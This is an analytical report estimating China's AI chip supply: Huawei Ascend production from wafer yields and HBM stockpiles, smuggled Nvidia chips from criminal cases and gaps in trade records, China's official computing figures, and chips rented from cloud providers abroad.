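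Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip revenue in a form that allows the same calculation, so analysts estimate its output from factory production instead. Factories print circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers, then cut each wafer into rectangular dies. The number of finished chips depends on how many wafers Huawei gets, how many dies fit on each wafer, what share of the dies work (the yield), and how many still work after being assembled with memory. Each 910C or newer 950-series chip needs two main dies.

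Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, an Epoch AI report (Somala, 2026), illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips worked, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. At that rate, about 18% of the dies for Huawei's 910C AI chip, which measure around 665 square millimetres, would work, compared with about 35% of the 950's, which measure around 400. More of the 950's smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce over three times as many working dies. These yields are only illustrative, but they show how much an estimate based on wafers depends on yield, which outsiders can't observe.

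An analyst who looked only at Chinese factories would also have missed many of the chips. A teardown of a 910C found dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from a South Korean company, either Samsung or SK Hynix. According to Somala, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by using an intermediary to obtain roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers.

Somala's own estimate for 2026 is based on memory, which is now the scarcest part. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Somala assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost to failed assembly. The remaining 2.8 million would be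 enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive assembly.

This remainder is very sensitive to the assumptions because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei could make only 150,000 more 910Cs if it received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, and 410,000 more if it received 90%.

Somala then adds 150,000 910Cs to the 280,000, on the assumption that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025. The full estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips:

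| Chip | Memory supply | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. The estimate of smuggled memory is even more doubtful. Somala infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converting the revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. About 230,000 chips, or some 160,000 H100e, depend on this estimate. However, the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

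Somala converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100e. In 2025 Huawei made about 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100e, so the number of chips nearly doubles while computing power rises by about two-thirds. Computing power grows more slowly because the 950 series has a lower 8-bit rating than the 910C, about 0.5 H100e per chip compared with nearly 0.8. A newspaper report that Huawei has doubled its production could easily lead readers to overestimate the growth in computing power.

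### Disagreements over Huawei's output

Published estimates for past years differ widely. Three estimates found by You and colleagues put 2024 production of the 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, while the Financial Times reported 200,000. Estimates for 2025 differ even more. The H100e figures below are calculated with the same ratings for every estimate: 0.34 for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
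|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | about 555,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | about 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | about 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | 300,000 | Not given | about 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 | 68,000 to 154,000 |

Bernstein, an investment research firm, counts only 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis, but its total in H100e is 30% lower because it counts many more of the slower model. You et al. suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If so, its figure omits Ascends made partly or wholly abroad and is a poor guide to how many Ascends Chinese labs could use.

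You et al. mostly follow SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed and it specialises in semiconductors. That choice is reasonable, but their 90% interval for 2025, from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, largely assumes it is right. Bernstein's estimate falls outside that interval, and giving it more weight would require a wider one.

ChinaTalk's Huawei figures, 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, are the sums of Epoch AI's best estimates for 2024 and 2025, so they are not independent evidence of how many chips Huawei made.

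The estimates for 2026 also conflict. According to IFP, a million chips under the January rule would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. If an H200 counts as one H100e, this implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100e, less than a third of what Somala expects from Huawei alone. Part of the difference may come from whether chips containing stockpiled foreign parts count as Chinese production.

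Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the number of chips installed at one site, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Using satellite images, company statements and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, it estimates that the site contains 910Bs and 910Cs totalling 81,000 H100e, about 12% of ChinaTalk's Huawei total. This confirms that Huawei has installed Ascends in large numbers, but researchers would have to find several more sites of that size to rule out the lower production estimates.

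### Rated speed and delivered speed

Even a perfect count of Huawei's chips would leave their real performance uncertain. Versions of the 910B have 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so ChinaTalk's figure of 600,000 chips amounts to between 170,000 and 243,000 H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is double the 16-bit rating.

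Delivered speed also depends on software, which has to divide a model among thousands of processors and keep them supplied with data. The most demanding customers have used Nvidia's CUDA for years. The software for Chinese chips is buggy, badly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Somala reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

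Identical hardware can run at very different speeds depending on the software. Somala cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

For now, H100e probably overstates how much training Huawei's chips can do. Nobody outside the companies knows the typical utilisation of a large Ascend cluster, so there is no reliable discount to apply. If it were 25% where H100s would achieve 40%, Huawei's 700,000 H100e would do the training work of about 440,000 H100s. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 suggests that Chinese chips can now complete a very large training run, and the gap in utilisation should shrink as more labs find and report faults in Huawei's software.

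### Epoch AI's sales, ownership and import data

Epoch AI maintains three datasets relevant to China, each measuring something different. The sales dataset contains the estimates of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips described above, along with Google's and Amazon's own chips. Its documentation does not cover Alibaba, Cambricon or the other Chinese suppliers, which account for about 200,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count.

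The ownership dataset divides those sales among buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies did. It also finds that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, measured by rated speed. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

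The explanatory notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describe two further limits. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. The dataset also treats China as a single owner, so it cannot separate ByteDance's share from Alibaba's.

Epoch AI launched the newest of the three on 27 October 2026. It uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to track where chips end up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

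The 5% and 10% figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first measures legal purchases by Chinese companies, the second is based on location, and they may cover different periods. Smuggling probably explains part of the gap. The ownership data deliberately excludes smuggled servers, but the import data includes any that Chinese customs officers record as ordinary imports. Officers apparently record some this way, since Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded far more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as exports to China.

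Customs data is independent of Nvidia's accounts, but it is imprecise because countries classify goods by codes much broader than "AI chip". World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that the codes usually grouped under AI cover all chips, computers and parts, and that the trade database it uses puts Taiwan, where TSMC is based, in a category called "Other Asia".

An analyst can distinguish AI servers from office computers by looking for shipments with a very high value per machine, since an eight-chip H800 server cost around $280,000. But the analyst can't tell from the value which AI chips are inside, and the same amount of money can buy very different amounts of computing power, as the H20 and H800 prices show.

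### Testing the count against China's official figure

China's National Data Administration, a government agency, reported that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. A reader of ChinaTalk's article had already pointed to the same number in a speech on the agency's website. Neither account gives the precision of the operations, which is needed to compare the total with other estimates.

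An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and twice that for 8-bit operations. The official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit.

ChinaTalk's count barely changes between 8-bit and 16-bit precision, because most of the chips in it, like the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. ChinaTalk counts about 1.37 million H100e of legally imported and Chinese-made chips, or 1.8 million with its estimate of smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading of the official figure falls between these totals. The 8-bit reading is lower than ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made chips alone, which would mean either the count is much too high or the government leaves out a large part of the country's hardware.

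The 16-bit reading is therefore more plausible, but the match could be partly luck, because officials may include older processors that ChinaTalk ignores and miss servers in private company data centres. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses a list of verified Chinese computing sites treats the total as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque.

The official figures also grow surprisingly fast. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) quoted the head of the same agency, who put the total at 780,000 petaflops in August 2025. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gave the industry ministry's figure of 2.185 million petaflops for the end of June 2026.

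| Official figure | Petaflops | H100s if 16-bit | H100s if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 2025 | 780,000 | 0.79 million | 0.39 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590,000 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185,000 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |

If the figures measure 16-bit performance, China would have added the equivalent of about 820,000 H100s between the August announcement and the end of the year. Huawei produced about 530,000 H100 equivalents in all of 2025, and Nvidia's legal H20 sales had been halted in April. Even if the figures measure 8-bit performance, China would have added about 410,000, which is a lot for a few months. The August figure may have described an earlier date, and some data centres may have switched on chips bought long before. It is also quite possible that the agency changed what it counts, in which case the jump would reflect that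 change more than new chips.

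## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are in addition to the 1.37 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted. Some analysts start from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then estimate how many others went unnoticed. Others look for servers that appear in one country's trade records but not in another's. Published central estimates of the total smuggled through 2025 run from about 450,000 to 660,000 H100e, and each estimate's range extends from less than half its central figure to more than double it.

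### Known cases

In most of the large schemes, a little-known company in Southeast Asia orders far more servers than its business seems to need, and somebody then ships them to China. The seller records an ordinary sale to Thailand or Malaysia.

The largest criminal case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged several people at the company, including a co-founder, alleging that they steered about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred.

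Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the trade, estimates that the Supermicro case involved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of 141,000 H100e. Prosecutors give a figure only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. If only those servers arrived, and they had the same mix of chips, the total would be about 29,000 H100e.

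The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia, is weaker. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The number diverted could be anywhere from zero to 50,000, which is the range Epoch AI uses.

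Nvidia's sales records may also miss some of what Megaspeed received. Nvidia says it cut the company off in 2025, but Bloomberg found another $787 million of imports after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

The table groups the cases that Epoch AI had collected by April 2026. The figures are rounded and do not add up exactly.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status of the evidence |
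|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | US investigation; the company denies smuggling |
| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 | Criminal case; its chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Three brokers | 9,200 | 9,200 | Press investigations |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Five smaller cases | 7,700 | 7,300 | Court cases and press reports |
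| **Total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** | |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total, but no court has ruled that either set of chips was smuggled. Less than 1% comes from Hao Global, the case where Epoch AI takes the number of chips that reached China from a plea deal.

Prosecutors have since charged a Chinese national over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, that would be about 7,300 chips. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all of Epoch AI's cases combined, but the claim rests on two unnamed sources, and the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

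Physical evidence is rarer and usually covers few chips. After reports that some of its servers had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte checked their serial numbers and found that it had shipped the machines to a buyer in Malaysia towards the end of 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). A serial number is much better evidence than a broker's claim because it links a particular machine to a particular sale.

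C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, used trade data to identify 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At that price, about $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain only about 450 chips. The study is good evidence that these routes exist, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. C4ADS itself considers its totals almost certainly too low.

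Few of these cases lead to a named AI lab. US officials have alleged that DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Chinese financing filings describe Moonshot as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, though the labs could have rented those chips abroad.

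### From known cases to a total

The first widely used estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and divert some of them.

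CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been advertising the same servers.

All three estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analyst gives each unknown, such as the number of smugglers, a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, combines them into a total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The median is the middle result, and the uncertainty interval is the range containing the central 90% of results. This method shows how the uncertainties combine, but it can't correct a badly guessed range.

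Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first estimates diversion, its term for chips leaving the legal supply chain. A simplified version of the calculation starts with the 282,000 H100e in known cases. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the total to about 190,000. Epoch AI then assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which leaves 152,000, and that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion. Multiplying by four gives about 610,000 H100e. The full simulation, which treats each case separately, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

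The next table changes one assumption at a time in the simplified calculation.

| Assumption changed | Total, H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| Detection rate of 10% | 1.5 million |
| Detection rate of 60% | 250,000 |
| Detection rate of 80% | 190,000 |
| None of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 430,000 |
| All of them did | 780,000 |
| Nobody had discovered the Supermicro case | 270,000 |

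The detection rate matters most, and the evidence for it is poor. Epoch AI bases its median on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals. That is reasonable, but chip smuggling is only a few years old, and its detection rate could be higher or lower than that for tax evasion. The report gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

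Using a single detection rate for all cases is also a problem because large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. A company would struggle to justify 100 megawatts of servers in Bangkok, for example. If investigators have already found most of the large schemes, multiplying the chips in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases by four greatly overstates the total. The simplified calculation puts the number of undetected chips at about 460,000 H100e, more than three times the total alleged in the Supermicro case. Cases that surfaced later in 2026 suggest that many chips had gone unnoticed, but so far they add up to far less than the calculated amount.

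Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle values (on a logarithmic scale) are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000 and the two highest give 1.8 million, which is why estimates of this kind have long upper tails.

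For 2025, the researchers widened their range for the number of sellers to 20–200 because journalists had published fewer counts. They also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when Chinese companies could not buy the H20. The Financial Times reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, had handled almost $400 million of chips during that period. Epoch AI then raised the total to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through dealers reporters could find. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

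Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion, and estimated 660,000 H100e with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is probably too narrow. Its lower end is higher than either method's. Averaging can justifiably narrow a range when errors are independent and can cancel out, but these methods use some of the same cases and press reports. If Epoch AI had instead assumed that either method could be the right one, the lower end would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

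By the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power physically in China. Epoch AI added this estimate to its chip-ownership data on 30 April 2026. Chinese totals taken from that data since then therefore include smuggled chips, unlike the earlier share of just over 5%.

### Why the estimates differ

ChinaTalk took CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and counted each chip as one H100 equivalent (H100e). It added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation, for a total of 452,000 H100e. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

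| | CNAS, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The smuggled chips in CNAS's estimate come to only 103,000 H100e because CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. If ChinaTalk had used that figure for 2024, its total would have been about 415,000.

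Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. ChinaTalk's 2025 medians imply an average of 1.44 H100e per chip, and Epoch AI's imply 1.71. Epoch AI's median for the year is 168,000 H100e higher, with about 92,000 of the difference coming from its larger number of chips and 76,000 from its newer mix. Epoch AI's mix is better supported, since the Supermicro indictment, the Financial Times investigation and the missing Megaspeed chips all point to large numbers of B200s.

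Another 19,000 of the difference comes from 2024, and the last 24,000 comes from how the two groups combined the years. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is the sum of two yearly medians. Epoch AI took the median of the two-year total, which is higher than the sum of the yearly medians when both years have long upper tails. Epoch AI's yearly medians add up to only 639,000.

The general agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method, and all three rely on a few press investigations.

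ChinaTalk's simulation also shows how much a single case can change these estimates. Before news of the Supermicro case broke, its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. The estimate was already supposed to include undetected schemes like this one, so it should not have moved so much. The original range had probably allowed too little for very large schemes.

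Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would not show how many work in large training clusters. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a smuggled cluster and that it is unclear how well other engineers can repair one. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, far fewer than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. Some chips may also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

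### Gaps between trade records

Trade records can help check estimates of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught, because both the exporting and importing countries should record a shipment. A smuggler has good reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia, which has required permits to ship American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar false declaration in October. The importer in China has much less reason to lie, because selling these chips is legal there.

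China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price and mix of the Supermicro servers, $3 billion would mean roughly 170,000 H100e smuggled through one country, a quarter of Epoch AI's median. That fits the models reasonably well, but lawful trade could explain some of the difference. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who resells them to China, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin. Malaysia does have such factories. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese company Wiwynn assembles servers in Johor, and Supermicro's plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

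Nanos and colleagues made a bolder argument in a December 2026 article for SemiAnalysis. They report that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. They acknowledge that part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sends them. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The same happens to an ordinary server that passes through a lawful distributor in Singapore. The ratio is so high mainly because Taiwan reports very few direct shipments. It shows that most Taiwanese servers reach China indirectly, but not how many contain AI chips.

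The price evidence is better. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. That is many times the price of an ordinary server and more than an eight-chip H800 server cost. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for shipments to the United States. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of the units must be AI servers, and put their value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e if all the chips were B200s.

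Some of this could still be lawful. If customs officers count a full rack as one unit, a rack of ordinary servers could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Legal H200 sales also began in 2026, the year the average price jumped. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, enough for 5,000 eight-chip servers. Even at $400,000 each, those servers would account for only about $2 billion of the $11 billion. Smuggling on a very large scale therefore most likely explains the prices, though the exact amount is much less certain.

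Figures for shipments into Southeast Asia are harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The servers may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, and exporters were rushing to ship before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

### The 1.5-gigawatt claim

SemiAnalysis's estimate of the total is higher than the others. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's Accelerator Model, a subscription product that tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

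The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each one needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip, which is about what a B200 draws without the rest of its server. Nvidia's eight-chip servers draw up to about 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 14.3 kilowatts with B200s. At those ratings, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s or 840,000 B200s, which would have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s.

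SemiAnalysis's November 2026 estimate is two or three times Epoch AI's median, but it probably includes most of 2026. Adding the 550,000 H100e implied by the 2026 trade figures to Epoch AI's 660,000 gives about 1.2 million, at the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range. The two firms may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

SemiAnalysis sees more chips leaving the countries that make them than it can find in data centres outside China, and infers that many of the missing chips are in China. But chips in warehouses or unreported data centres elsewhere would also be missing from its count. Nvidia gave this explanation for Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. SemiAnalysis says it also has private sources, which could make the inference much stronger, but outsiders can't check them.

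### Nvidia's replies

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he believed the chips were diverted further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold them to computer manufacturers. Nvidia maintains that it has complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

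In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he said Nvidia was still investigating. Because the testimony is about what Nvidia believed, it is compatible with any of the estimates above. It also does not fit easily with his earlier assurance that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

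Nvidia could eventually provide much better data. It has developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, even after its direct customers resell them. But Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, and an operator planning to send its servers to China would have the most reason to refuse.

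## Estimating chips rented outside China

When a Chinese lab rents chips abroad, the chips don't pass through Chinese customs or appear as property in the lab's accounts. Oracle and ByteDance, for example, have a joint cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia's trade records show servers arriving, but only the contract connects them to ByteDance, and the cloud provider generally doesn't have to name its customer publicly. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". It is also the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, at about 1.03 million H100 equivalents.

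Several companies can stand between the chips and the user. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by a third company, YTL. YTL's list of tenants would probably include Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

An analyst could also count some of Megaspeed's chips twice. If one estimate treats all 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported as rented capacity, and another treats the 50,000 that Nvidia couldn't find in its audit as smuggled, adding the two estimates counts those 50,000 twice.

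### Reported contracts and sites

Few reports of deals include the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one exception, Tencent's $1.2 billion agreement in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e. The price works out at $80,000 per chip, or $3.04 an hour if the contract runs for three years and $1.83 if it runs for five. An analyst who knew only the value of such a deal would have to guess the hourly price and the length of the contract to estimate the number of chips.

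ByteDance has reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, or some 90,000 H100e. ChinaTalk cites Wall Street Journal reporting on ByteDance's work with a provider called Aolani Cloud. US licences reportedly let each Chinese customer buy at most 75,000 H200s, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). The Malaysian rental would therefore give ByteDance more rated computing power than all the H200s it could lawfully buy.

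The Tencent and ByteDance deals total about 128,000 H100e, an eighth of ChinaTalk's estimate. Much of the rest depends on the Oracle cluster in Johor, which ChinaTalk calls the biggest variable in its calculation. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and the cluster might eventually reach about 250,000 B300e, or roughly 625,000 H100e at 8-bit ratings. An estimate that includes the cluster at its planned size will therefore be far higher than one that includes only the chips already running.

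The evidence from other countries is thinner. ChinaTalk lists the number of chips as confirmed, within a narrow range, for INF Tech, a Shanghai company that uses Nvidia hardware in Indonesia. For Thailand, the main evidence is a statement in the summer of 2026 by Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips there. The AFP article on his statement, carried by China Money Network, doesn't give the number of chips or their owner. Kratsios may have better information than he made public, but his statement alone can't be turned into an estimate. It also doesn't show that Moonshot broke any rule, because renting from a Thai company was lawful at the time on the usual reading of BIS's advice.

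Public tenders give some further clues, because universities and state research institutes often have to publish what cloud capacity they want. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. But a tender doesn't show whether a provider supplied what the buyer wanted, and private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to publish tenders.

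Cloud companies' financial filings have the opposite weakness. They help analysts estimate how many chips a provider owns but rarely identify the customers.

Electricity figures are even less useful, at least in Malaysia. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a minister said in November that the country had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That could power about 13 million of Nvidia's B200s at their servers' rated power, or over 30 million H100e. The leading chip designers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, so most of that demand must come from ordinary computing or from capacity that nobody has built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and that half of the planned capacity was meant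 for Chinese clients.

### Three estimates

ChinaTalk used the same kind of simulation for rentals as for smuggling. It gave each known project by ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba in Southeast Asia a range of possible sizes, and added ranges for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tenders and press reports. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

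That range is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk considers remote access harder to estimate than smuggling, yet the range's upper end is only three times its lower end, compared with seven times for ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk knows least about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, but did not know how many neoclouds had agreed.

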